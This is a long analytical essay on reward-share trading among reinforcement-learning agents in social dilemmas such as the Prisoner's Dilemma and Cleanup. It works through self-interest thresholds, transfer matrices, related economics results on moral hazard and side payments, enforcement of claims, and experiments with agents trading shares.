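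The worst case also sets the self-interest level in the earlier variant of Kölle and colleagues' payoffs, in which a lone defector earns 0.5 instead of 0. When an agent cooperates against a defector, it lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2.5, so a retained share below 5/7 would be enough. Against a cooperator, it lowers its own reward by 1.5 and raises the other's by 2, so the retained share must be below 4/7, which is the self-interest level.

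Repeating the game for a fixed number of rounds doesn't change how large a claim makes cooperation pay. Willis and colleagues argue this by backward induction. In the last round, agents have no future to consider, so they play as they would in a single game. Their choices in the round before can't affect the last one, so they play that round the same way, and so on back to the first.

### More agents, smaller stakes

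Now suppose that there are n agents, and that cooperating costs an agent c and spreads a total benefit b equally over the n − 1 others. The agent bears s × c of the cost. It holds a share of (1 − s)/(n − 1) in each of the other agents, whose rewards rise by b in total. Cooperating therefore pays if

b(1 − s)/(n − 1) > s × c

which gives

s* = b / (b + c(n − 1))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the level is 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. A hundred agents could keep only about 3 per cent of their own rewards, compared with 1 per cent under team reward. Cooperating still lowers one agent's reward while benefiting many others, so an agent that gives its shares to everyone has only a tiny stake in each agent it helps.

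This decline depends on the total benefit staying the same as the group grows. If each cooperator instead brings b to every other agent, for example by publishing something they can all use, the total benefit grows with the group and the level stays at b/(b + c) for any number of agents.

### Giving shares to the right neighbour

Equal division can also waste shares. Willis and colleagues built two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma for three agents. In both, cooperating costs an agent 1 and brings the others a total of 3. In the symmetrical version, the other two agents receive 1.5 each. In the cyclical version, one neighbour receives all 3. Agent 1 helps agent 2, agent 2 helps agent 3, and agent 3 helps agent 1.

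If every agent divides its shares equally, the level is 3/5 in both versions. But in the cyclical version, half of those shares go to an agent whose behaviour makes no difference to the giver. The agents can do better by giving shares only to the neighbour that helps them:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From agent 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **From agent 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
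| **From agent 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If agent 1 cooperates, it bears three-quarters of the loss of 1 and receives a quarter of agent 2's gain of 3. These amounts are equal, so the threshold is 3/4, as it is for two agents.

Willis and colleagues call this higher figure the general self-interest level, g*. For each transfer matrix that makes cooperation dominant, they take the smallest share that any agent retains. The largest of these values is g*, and a matrix that achieves it is a minimal transfer matrix.

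In the symmetrical version, g* is no higher than s*. Each agent affects the other two equally, so only the total size of its claims on them matters, and redistributing shares cannot increase that total for every agent at once. Any matrix works if each agent keeps 3/5 of its own reward and holds shares in the others' rewards totalling 2/5.

To find a minimal transfer matrix for other games, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries of the matrix and an extra variable z, which the program makes as large as possible. The constraints are:

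- Each diagonal entry is at least z.
- Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and each row sums to one.
- For each agent and each combination of choices by the others, defecting must not bring the agent more than cooperating after transfers.

The last condition is linear because each agent's reward after transfers is a weighted sum of the game's rewards, which are known numbers. In one three-agent game with no pattern to its payoffs, equal division gave a level of 0.364, and the program raised it to 0.487.

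The method becomes impractical for large groups because a game with n agents has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints of the last kind, which is 12 for three agents and 5,120 for ten. On an ordinary laptop, one test game took 0.02 seconds to solve with eight agents and 86 seconds with 17, and the time roughly tripled with each additional agent. Just listing the payoffs of a 30-agent game takes about 30 billion numbers.

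Some larger games have enough structure to solve by hand. Willis and colleagues placed agents on graphs, with connected agents playing a two-player game and each agent choosing one action for all of its connections. With the Prisoner's Dilemma as the two-player game, the results for b = 3 and c = 1 are:

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | General level for n agents | With 10 agents | As n grows |
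|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | b/(b + c) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| All others equally | b/(b + c(n − 1)) | 1/4 | 0 |
| All others, with the effect halving at each step around a circle | No simple formula given | Not given | 3/7 |
| A single "tycoon", who in turn benefits everyone | b/(b + c(n − 1)) | 1/4 | 0 |

With equal division, all four follow the same formula and fall towards zero. On the circle, a cooperator affects every other agent, but in a very large group about half of the benefit goes to its two immediate neighbours. Holding shares in those two neighbours' rewards is enough to make it cooperate. Agents further away don't have to give it shares, because they use theirs to make their own neighbours cooperate.

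The level can be low even when agents have few connections, as in the tycoon game. With ten agents, each of the nine ordinary agents benefits only the tycoon, so all nine need a share of the tycoon's single reward. The tycoon can keep 1/4 and give each of them 1/12, which is just enough to make them cooperate if they also keep no more than 1/4 of their own rewards.

In return, the ordinary agents need to give the tycoon only 1/12 each. Each must also give away another two-thirds of its reward, because keeping it would make defection worthwhile again. Who receives this surplus doesn't affect cooperation, but it greatly affects how well off each agent ends up.

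These levels come from games in which all agents choose once, at the same time. A Markov game usually has too many states and policies for such calculations, so researchers estimate its self-interest level by training agents at different retained shares.

### Dominant or merely stable

Willis and colleagues set a strong condition, that cooperation be dominant. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, require only that some outcome with the highest possible welfare be a Nash equilibrium, though the agents may still fail to reach that outcome.

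Apt and Schäfer add a multiple α of welfare to each agent's reward, so that agent i receives

rᵢ + α × (the sum of all rewards)

The selfishness level is the smallest α for which a welfare optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. For a given optimum, the required α is the largest ratio of an agent's gain from a profitable deviation to the resulting loss of welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Kölle and colleagues, a defector gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, so welfare falls by 1 and α is 1.

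This raises the same question as built-in altruism, of where the additional reward comes from, but Apt and Schäfer also give a version that adds nothing. Dividing every agent's reward by 1 + αn restores the original total and leaves each agent's preferences unchanged. What remains is a reward exchange with a retained share of

s = (1 + α)/(1 + αn)

For α = 1 and two agents, this is 2/3, the threshold found earlier.

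The two demands give the same figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken but not for Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, since an agent gets 4 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 3 by defecting. The selfishness level is therefore zero, and the agents need no shares. The two-thirds figure from Willis and colleagues is the amount needed to make an agent cooperate even when it expects the other to defect. That figure may well be more useful for learning agents, because an agent has no reason to expect cooperation at the start of training.

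Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often gave an infinite level. In their example, both agents get 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, and no amount of shared welfare changes that. Willis and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition of a dilemma excludes such games. This game is excluded because switching from B to A does not raise welfare when the other agent stays at B.

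Their definition also excludes games in which too many agents can cooperate. They built a three-agent example, Too Many Cooks in Prison, where welfare is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. With equal transfers and a retained share of 3/5, each of the three best outcomes is an equilibrium, but nothing determines which agent defects. If the agents agree on this beforehand, an unequal transfer matrix can make their chosen outcome dominant. But each agent can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward, less than under team reward.

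The two-agent version of Cleanup has much the same difficulty. If both agents clean, nobody picks apples, so the best arrangement has one cleaner and one picker. Large enough shares can make an agent willing to take either role, but they do not determine which agent should clean and which should pick.

### When small deviations always pay

The selfishness level can be infinite even in games that don't pose a coordination problem. In Apt and Schäfer's model of the tragedy of the commons, for example, each agent takes a fraction xᵢ of a shared resource and earns xᵢ × (1 − the total taken). Welfare is highest when the agents together take half of the resource.

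Suppose two agents take 0.25 each, and one increases its take to 0.26. It gains 0.0024 while welfare falls by 0.0001, so the ratio of its gain to the welfare loss is 24. If it takes 0.251 instead, the ratio is 249. The ratio has no upper limit because, at the optimum, a tiny increase in one agent's take benefits that agent but barely affects welfare. An agent that keeps more than 1/n of its reward can therefore gain by taking slightly too much.

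The infinite level here means that only team reward produces the exact optimum, but smaller exchanges of shares still raise welfare. If both agents maximise their rewards after an exchange with retained share s, each takes s/(1 + 2s) in equilibrium. Welfare is 0.222 with no exchange, out of a possible 0.25. A retained share of three-quarters raises it to 0.24, and one of 0.6 raises it to 0.248. When agents can cooperate to varying degrees, as in most Markov games, exchanges too small to reach the threshold may still bring much of the benefit.

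The selfishness level, α, can also understate the effect of group size. In a public goods game, agents contribute to a fund that grows by some factor and is then divided equally among them. With a factor of 3, α rises only from 0.35 for ten agents to 0.485 for a hundred, while the corresponding retained share falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. The retained share falls so far because α is a multiple of the whole group's welfare, which includes the rewards of ten times as many agents in the larger group.

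### When the cost stays private

All these thresholds assume that a share includes part of the cost of cooperating as well as part of the proceeds. But some costs never appear in the reward that agents trade. For example, a firm might share its sales revenue with a partner but pay its staff entirely by itself.

In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 2, suppose each agent pays the cost of 1 itself. Selling its own proceeds no longer makes cooperation any cheaper, so the term m disappears and agent 1's gain from cooperating is

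2n − 1

Agent 1 now needs more than half of agent 2's proceeds to gain from cooperating. With equal swaps, the retained share must be below one half instead of two-thirds. Equal division, which resolved every dilemma in the earlier analysis, leaves both agents indifferent here. If the benefit were only 1.5, both would defect under equal division.

The condition also gets harder much faster as the group grows. If the benefit b is spread equally over the others, cooperating pays only if

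s < 1 − c(n − 1)/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/3 for two agents and 1/3 for three. With four agents it is zero, so even agents that gave away all their proceeds would only be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. No other transfer matrix helps, because each agent would need claims totalling more than one agent's entire proceeds, and there are not enough proceeds for everyone to have that. In the cyclical version, each agent needs only a third of its neighbour's proceeds and can keep up to two-thirds of its own, however large the group is.

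Whether a cost is private depends on what the designer includes in the reward. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans gives up the apples it could have picked in that time. Those apples would have counted as reward, so anyone holding a share in the cleaner also loses part of that reward. But if dividends come only from positive rewards, a cost imposed as a separate negative reward falls entirely on the agent that incurred it.

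Economists study this as a form of moral hazard, in which someone's effort is hidden and others bear part of the consequences. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem also arises when shares are not fixed proportions. Each member of a team chooses an effort and bears the burden of it alone. The team can observe only its total output, which a sharing rule divides among the members. The theorem is that no rule that always distributes exactly the whole output can make the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004) gives a full proof in a set of notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*.

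Effort is at the efficient level when one more unit costs a member exactly what it adds to output. A member will choose that level only if its pay rises by the full value of what it adds. But if output rises by 1, the members' pay can rise by only 1 in total, so they cannot all receive the full increase.

As Border points out, this argument covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output. His full proof also covers rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. If output falls slightly short, nobody can tell who caused the shortfall, so the rule must cut each member's pay by enough to deter that member from shirking. Near the efficient level, shirking saves a member almost exactly what the team loses, so the cuts must add up to about n times the lost output. But if the rule always pays out the whole output, the cuts can add up only to the lost output itself.

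For example, suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts, and each member's effort a costs it a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per member. With equal shares, each member collects only 1/n of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/n. Two members then produce a surplus of 0.75 after costs, out of a possible 1, and ten members produce 0.95 out of a possible 5.

A team can avoid the problem by leaving some output undistributed. In the two-member case, efficient output is 2 and each member's effort costs 0.5. A rule could pay each member 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Neither then gains by shirking alone, but the remaining 0.8 has to go to an outsider or be wasted. Holmstrom took this as a reason for firms to have owners who do not supply all the labour. But the rule meets only the weaker condition of a Nash equilibrium, because if one member makes no effort, the other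 does best to make none either.

Reward shares cannot use this solution, because the rows of a transfer matrix sum to one. But agents in a Markov game have an advantage over Holmstrom's team, since each has its own reward rather than a share of a single total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with private costs, each agent's choice affects only the other agent's proceeds. If the agents swap all their proceeds, each bears its own cost of 1 and receives the whole benefit of 2 that it creates. Its gain from cooperating then equals the gain in welfare, and no reward is wasted.

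*Joint Production in Teams*, a later economics paper, gives a general condition for teams whose output has several separately measured parts. If each of n members chooses a single level of effort, an efficient rule that pays out the whole output generally exists only if there are more than n/(n − 1) parts. Two parts are enough for any team of three or more, but a team of two normally needs three. The complete swap works with two parts only because each agent's proceeds depend on one agent's choice. However, the paper's condition allows rules that divide the output in any way, for instance with bonuses for reaching a target, whereas a reward share always pays the same proportion.

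## Whether self-interested agents would trade claims

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes the better choice for both agents if each trades more than a third of its reward for an equal share of the other's. But each agent starts with its whole reward and no share of anyone else's, so the trade happens only if both choose to make it. The second part of the argument is that self-interested agents will choose to trade.

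### Reasons to trade

Schmid and colleagues rely on voluntary exchange. Agents trade only when they expect to gain, so a market can put their selfishness to use.

Trading an ordinary good benefits both sides because they value it differently. In the race for a coin, for example, the coin was worth 1 to one agent and 2 to the other. But a share yields the same reward to whoever holds it. If two agents make the same forecast of agent 1's rewards and discount the future equally, then a tenth of those rewards is worth the same to the buyer and the seller. Unless the trade changes how an agent behaves, one side can gain only what the other loses.

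Agents may trade because they differ in patience. A reward of 1 per step is worth 10 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 to one with 0.95, so the more patient agent would buy the claim from the other. Agents may also trade because their forecasts differ, but then at least one forecast is wrong, and the agent that relies on it may lose by trading. Neither kind of trade has much to do with cooperation.

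Kölle and colleagues offer diversification as a different reason to trade. They argue that an agent relying only on its own reward faces substantial risk, and that, according to portfolio theory, a rational investor should spread its holdings. With n agents, a perfectly diversified agent would hold 1/n of everyone's reward, which is the same as team reward.

Shares do reduce risk. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose at random. Each then averages −1.5 per round, with a variance of 1.25. If they swap 50 per cent of their rewards, the average stays the same but the variance drops to 0.125.

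The average doesn't change, and the average is what a standard learner maximises. A Q-value, for example, takes no account of how widely the return varies. Such a learner has no reason to pay for lower risk, or even to accept it as a gift. Kölle and colleagues also write that diversification increases expected returns, which is a mistake. The expected return of a mixture is just the weighted average of the expected returns of its parts. (An investor can use the reduced risk to buy riskier assets that pay more, but that is a further decision.)

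A designer could make a learner risk-averse, for instance by subtracting a penalty for variance from its return. Even this might not help much, because once both agents have learned to defect, each gets −2 in every round and has no risk to reduce by diversifying.

### What a share costs if nobody changes

In the 2022 workshop version of their paper, Kölle and colleagues used a model with prices to try to show how trading would start. They dropped the model from the later version.

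Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, agent 1's expected loss per round simplifies to

L = 2 + θ₁ − 2θ₂

This is 2 if both agents always defect and 1 if both always cooperate. Over infinitely many rounds with discount factor γ, the loss adds up to L/(1 − γ).

Each agent in the model adjusts its shares the same way it adjusts its policy, in the direction that raises its own return. Selling shares raises agent 1's return at a rate of L/(1 − γ) per unit sold, because agent 1 passes part of its losses to agent 2, whose return falls at the same rate. Agent 2 therefore wants to buy none. The amount traded is the smaller of what the seller wants to sell and what the buyer wants to buy, so the agents trade nothing. Kölle and colleagues note that agent 2 would refuse the first share even if it were free.

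Making the rewards positive doesn't solve this. If every payoff were 3 higher, agent 2 would accept a free share, but agent 1 would refuse to give it away.

Kölle and colleagues therefore introduce a broker, which has perfect information and seeks no profit. It sets the price of agent 1's shares at −L/(1 − γ). The price is negative, so the seller pays the buyer. With γ = 0.9 and both agents defecting, agent 1's whole future reward is worth −20, and a tenth of it is priced at −2. Agent 1 therefore pays 2 to agent 2, which takes the tenth. Agent 1 keeps rewards worth −18 and has paid 2, so its total is still −20. Agent 2 has taken on −2 and received 2, so its total is also unchanged.

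While behaviour stays fixed, a fair price can only make both agents indifferent between trading and not trading. Kölle and colleagues assume that indifferent agents trade, so the broker sets a new price, the agents trade another block, and so on. If indifferent agents didn't trade, no share would ever change hands, and self-interest gives no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

Kölle and colleagues ran these equations for 100 episodes. The shares rose to a cap of 50 per cent, the probability of cooperation rose to 100 per cent, and the total reward approached its optimum. However, the model does not let agents buy back their own shares or sell the other agent's, so holdings can only rise. Once they pass a third, cooperation follows from the equations. Kölle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply reinforcement learning here, but they infer that a learner should behave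 in much the same way. That inference seems too strong to me as support for the second claim, because no agent in the simulation chooses to trade based on what it would gain.

The model nearly gives self-interested agents a real reason to trade. Its equations evaluate a trade under the policies the agents will have after their next learning step, and those policies depend on the shares. But Kölle and colleagues treat the policies as fixed when they calculate the gain from a trade, so the calculation leaves out any gain that comes from changing how the agents behave.

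Suppose the calculation includes the change in policy, and let k = α/(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. If neither agent holds shares yet, each unit that agent 1 sells raises its own next probability of cooperating by k and agent 2's by 2k, compared with not selling. Agent 1 then gains L + 3k per round instead of L. Agent 2 still loses L, because what it gains from agent 1's extra cooperation equals what it loses by cooperating more itself. Agent 1's gain now exceeds agent 2's loss, so both agents benefit at some prices. This works only while both agents still cooperate some of the time, because a small share doesn't raise their probabilities of cooperating once these have reached zero.

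### Three trades that change nothing

Equal swaps don't need a broker, since the two payments would cancel out, but the agents still need a motive to swap. While both defect, each earns −2, so swapping any proportion of their rewards leaves both with −2.

If the agents swap in blocks of 10 per cent, they have to trade four times before anything improves:

| Swaps completed | Retained share | Gain from cooperating | Reward per round if each agent plays its best action |
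|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |

The reward stays flat for three trades and then jumps. An agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to make any of the first three. An ordinary reinforcement learner also considers later rewards, but it has to discover them first. The agents would have to make the first three trades through random exploration, and then learn to cooperate before further exploration reversed those trades.

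The outcome is different if agents have foresight. Suppose two agents decide once, before play begins, whether to swap 40 per cent of their rewards for the whole game, and the swap takes effect only if both sign. Each agent gets −1 per round if both sign and −2 otherwise, so signing is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, since one signature alone has no effect, but neither agent has any reason to prefer it.

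So the second claim holds for two agents that can foresee how shares will change behaviour and can make one lasting deal. They may still disagree about the terms. When both cooperate, agent 1 receives −1 + m − n, where m is the share of its own reward it has sold and n is the share it holds of agent 2's, so it would like to sell a lot and take little. If it sells its entire reward and takes 1 per cent of agent 2's, both agents still gain by cooperating, but agent 1 receives −0.01 per round and agent 2 receives −1.99, barely better than the −2 it would get with no deal. The agents can therefore bargain over almost the whole benefit of cooperation. The one-for-one rule in Kölle and colleagues' market fixes the terms in advance.

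An agent can also gain by giving shares away, as Schmid and colleagues suggest when they say that a price isn't essential. If 3 is added to every payoff, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and shares are worth having. Suppose agent 1 then gives agent 2 a 51 per cent share of its reward and asks for nothing in return. Agent 2 gains by cooperating, because it receives just over half of the 2 that its cooperation adds to agent 1's reward. Agent 1 still defects and earns 3, of which it keeps 1.47. Agent 2 earns nothing itself but receives the other 1.53. Both do better than they would under mutual defection, although their total of 3 is less than the possible 4.

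If both agents can make gifts at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each gives a third of its reward and both cooperate, provided that an indifferent agent cooperates. Each then receives 2. An agent that gave less would end the cooperation and receive at most 4/3, and an agent that gave more would lose the extra share for no benefit. But this requires each agent to predict how the other will respond to its gift, which independent learners don't do.

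### Choosing whether to share in every round

Kölle and colleagues also tested a version in which the agents could not make a lasting deal and instead chose every round whether to cooperate and whether to share. If both chose to share, the environment divided their combined reward equally. Otherwise, each kept its own. Both agents learned to defect, and their total reward settled at −4, the same as without sharing.

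The reason is visible once the two choices are combined into four possible actions. The table gives the row agent's reward:

| | Other shares, cooperates | Other shares, defects | Other keeps, cooperates | Other keeps, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share, cooperate** | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| **Share, defect** | −1.5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Keep, cooperate** | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| **Keep, defect** | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

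Suppose both agents share and cooperate, and each gets −1. Either agent can switch to keeping and defecting and get 0, while the other gets −3. Sharing doesn't protect against defection, because an agent can stop sharing in the same round that it defects.

Defecting without sharing isn't quite a dominant strategy, although Kölle and colleagues call it one. If the other agent shares and defects, sharing and cooperating earns −1.5, while defecting without sharing earns −2. Both agents defecting without sharing is still the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. In the other equilibria, the agents sometimes share, but both always defect.

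Learners reach this outcome by first dropping sharing and defecting, which never earns more than keeping and defecting and earns less against an agent that shares and cooperates. Sharing and cooperating is the best reply only to an agent that shares and defects, so once learners drop that strategy, keeping and defecting is the best reply to every strategy that remains.

If the agents had to decide whether to share before they chose how to act, cooperating would be the best choice whenever both had shared, so each would have good reason to share, as with the 40 per cent agreement. A claim therefore has to outlast the action it is meant to influence, and its issuer must not be able to cancel it alone. The swap market meets both requirements, because holdings carry over between steps and an agent can recover its own shares only if the other agrees.

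### When agents write their own side payments

Economists have studied whether self-interested parties will arrange such deals for much longer than computer scientists have. A common view, dating back to Ronald Coase, is that the parties will agree on contracts that lead to an efficient outcome if bargaining is free and property rights are clear. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) tests this view in a two-stage model. Players first make binding public promises of the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". They then play the game with the altered payoffs. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing.

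The outcome is still not always efficient, and side payments can even make an efficient game inefficient. Players use their promises to change the game in their own favour, which does not necessarily raise the total payoff. The published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), reports the same conclusion.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3:

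| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2, and neither can gain by holding back. But agent 1 can do better with different promises. It promises agent 2 a payment of 1.1 if only agent 2 contributes, and a payment of 3 if agent 1 contributes. The second promise makes agent 1 worse off contributing than holding back, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 sees this and contributes alone, since −1 + 1.1 is slightly more than the 0 it would get by holding back. Agent 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

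This trick needs payments that depend on actions, so it doesn't apply directly to reward shares. An agent can't use a share to penalise its own cooperation. In the example with gifts, where the agents could give only fixed proportions, mutual cooperation remained an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie make a similar point about earlier papers on matched contributions, which found efficient outcomes because they limited the promises agents could make. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to emerge that restrict the contracts people may sign. A market limited to reward shares could be such an institution, but only if the agents cannot also write richer contracts.

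Their result also depends on players making offers simultaneously, and the inefficiency arises mainly with two players. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficiency of a certain kind. Swaps differ from both arrangements because both sides must consent.

### Holding out for the improvement

Buying reward shares resembles a company takeover in that the buyer intends to change the value of what it buys. An outsider (the raider) could buy shares in a badly run company cheaply, improve the company and keep the profit. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed why this may fail when a company has many small shareholders.

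Suppose a share is worth 100 now and will be worth 120 after the improvement. A small shareholder assumes its decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds. If it expects success, it will refuse any price below 120, because it can keep the share and have 120 anyway. The raider must therefore pay the full improved value and has nothing left to cover the cost of the bid. *Activism and Takeovers* describes this as a second form of free-riding, in which shareholders demand the benefit of an activist's work in advance through the price, rather than receiving it after the work is done.

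The same could happen in a large version of Cleanup. Suppose one agent can clean the river by giving up a reward of 1 from apples, and this brings 0.3 to each of ten pickers, who would otherwise earn nothing. If all ten give the cleaner 40 per cent of their rewards, it receives 1.2, which is more than it loses. But the 1.08 it would receive from nine pickers is also enough, so the tenth does better to refuse and keep all of its 0.3 instead of 0.18.

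If a second picker also refuses, the cleaner gets only 0.96 and stops. Each of the other nine is therefore pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on its decision, and it does better keeping 0.18 than getting nothing. So cleaning is possible, but every picker would do best as the one that stays out. The common reward pool that Kölle and colleagues added to Cleanup lets agents stay out in this way.

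The takeover argument is much weaker in small groups. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus*, show that it depends on shareholders having equal holdings that they can't divide. When holdings are large and possibly unequal, a raider can capture a significant part of the gain. With two agents, the argument fails, because an agent knows that if it refuses to trade, the other will keep defecting.

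Grossman and Hart propose writing terms into the company's charter that keep some of the improvement's value from shareholders who hold out. That is hard to copy in Cleanup, where apples grow for everyone. An agreement that takes effect only if all agents sign may be more practical, since it makes every agent pivotal. But it also gives every agent a veto, which the agent could use to bargain for better terms.

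### Selling the claim later

Agents also have to keep the useful claims they acquire. *Ownership Dynamics and Asset Pricing with a Large Shareholder* (DeMarzo and Urošević, 2006) models an investor whose costly monitoring makes a company more valuable. A large stake gives her a reason to monitor but concentrates her risk. If she can't commit to holding it, she eventually trades until she holds the stake she would choose if she ignored her effect on the price, although this makes her monitoring inefficient. Each sale makes the next more tempting, because she loses less from a fall in the share price once she owns less. She sells immediately if the incentive problem is mild enough and gradually otherwise.

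*Delegated Blocks* (2024) presents this research as reassuring: if an investor can bear a lot of risk, the expected cost of monitoring won't stop it from holding a large stake. (The paper also argues that outcomes are very different when investors get this capacity to bear risk by delegating to a fund.) The two readings of this research are compatible, because how investors share risk determines the size of the stake, and whether that stake is large enough for good monitoring is a separate question.

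A standard learner is risk-neutral, so it lacks this motive to sell. Risk aversion might even help cooperation if agents trade only with one another, because equally risk-averse agents would tend towards equal holdings in everyone's rewards, which is team reward. The danger comes from outsiders willing to take on the risk, because claims held by an outsider don't change how the agents treat each other.

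Even agents that are indifferent to risk may sell their claims if the price is wrong. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have swapped 40 per cent of their rewards and both cooperate, receiving −1 each per round. The workshop model's broker sets prices from current behaviour, so it values 40 per cent of agent 2's reward at −0.4 per round. Agent 1 pays a third agent, which has no part in the game, the equivalent of 0.4 per round to take over its claim on agent 2. Without that claim, agent 1 loses 0.6 by cooperating, so it defects. Agent 2 still holds its share in agent 1's reward and continues to cooperate.

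| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Agent 2 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Third agent | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | −2 | −3 |

If the third agent had foreseen the defection, it would have demanded 1.2 per round. Agent 1 would not have sold, because the sale would have left it with −1.2. The arrangement therefore survives in this case if the third agent forecasts correctly, but not if it bases its forecast on past behaviour. The sale harms agent 2, which did not agree to it. Schmid and colleagues' argument for voluntary trade excludes such harm to outsiders. A market could prevent this sale by banning resale or by requiring agent 2's consent.

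### What makes a claim binding

All of these arrangements assume that agents pay what they owe, but agents have a strong incentive not to. For example, suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 added to every payoff, have swapped 40 per cent of their rewards and both cooperate. Each earns 2, pays 0.8 and receives 0.8. If one stops paying while the other continues, its income immediately rises from 2 to 2.8.

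This one breach also removes both agents' reason to cooperate, so both return to defection. If agent 1 no longer hands over a share of its reward, it bears the full loss of reward from cooperating, and its 40 per cent claim on agent 2 no longer makes up for it. Its gain from cooperating falls from 0.2 to −0.2. Agent 2 now gets nothing from agent 1's reward, so its gain falls from 0.2 to −0.6.

In the simulations, the environment enforces every trade. Elsewhere, trades would need another means of enforcement, and Willis and colleagues suggest several. Concern for reputation may be enough where agents expect to deal with each other again. People and companies can sign legal contracts and go to court over a breach. Smart contracts, which are programs usually stored on a blockchain, make a payment automatically once its conditions are met. In program games, each agent submits a program to act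 for it, and the programs can inspect or simulate one another beforehand to check that the others will do as agreed.

To enforce a share, somebody has to measure what an agent earned, though nobody has to prove what it did. An agent that owes 40 per cent of its reward can keep more by hiding some of it or by taking it in a form the contract doesn't count. A smart contract can divide money that passes through it but not benefits it has no record of. If an agent's reward is only a number inside its training program, it can be shared only if the designers of both agents agree to train them on the adjusted figures.

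## What happened when agents could trade shares

In two sets of experiments, learning agents chose their own shares. Kölle and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, with two or three agents. Schmid and colleagues used two larger games about scarce resources, with up to 16 agents. Both sets come from LMU Munich, and Kyrill Schmid worked on both. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the third claim, that agents will learn both which shares to choose and to cooperate.

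### Swaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Kölle and colleagues' market, each agent picks one of six actions at every step. Each action combines a game move (cooperate or defect) with a market move (try to acquire more of the other agent's reward, try to buy back its own, or do neither). A swap goes through only if both agents make the same market move in the same step.

Because shares trade one for one, both agents always have the same retained share, and there is no price. In effect, the agents jointly set a single number, which changes only when both agree. The experiment can show whether learners will agree to share, but not whether they can work out what a share is worth. Kölle and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest using a broker and a limit order book (a list of standing offers to buy and sell).

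Agents start each episode with all of their own reward, so the experimenters lengthened episodes from 5 steps to 40 to leave time for trading. An agent can see what both agents did in the last round, how much of its own reward it keeps, and whether a swap has just taken place and in which direction. These observations give 36 possible states if shares trade in blocks of 50 per cent, and 132 if they trade in blocks of 10 per cent.

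| Version | Who decides how much to share | Total reward per round after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shares | Nobody | −4 |
| Equal division | The experimenters | −2 |
| Choice to pool rewards in every round | The agents | −4 |
| Swaps of 50 per cent | The agents | −2 |
| Swaps of 10 per cent | The agents | −2 |

In the 50 per cent version, a single swap makes cooperation the better choice. The agents still learned slowly, and their rewards fell to the level of mutual defection before recovering. Kölle and colleagues do not explain the early fall. It may be because every episode starts with no shares swapped. When both agents act at random, as they do at the start of training, they spend about 46 per cent of the steps in that state, more than in either of the other two versions, so they get the most practice in the situation where defection is the better choice.

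They probably recover because each agent can see its retained share, so it can learn to defect when it holds no shares and to cooperate after a swap. Once it has learned this, a swap leads to −1 per round instead of −2, and an ordinary learner can discover that trading is worthwhile. Before then, swaps don't lower the rewards of two defectors, so they can reach large swaps by accident.

The version with 10 per cent blocks is the harder test, because the agents need four swaps before cooperation is in their individual interest. Agents acting at random would be at or past that point in fewer than a tenth of their steps, compared with more than half in the 50 per cent version. The trained agents still learned to cooperate. This result supports the third claim better than any other result with traded shares, because the agents had to get through a long stretch in which trading gave them no benefit.

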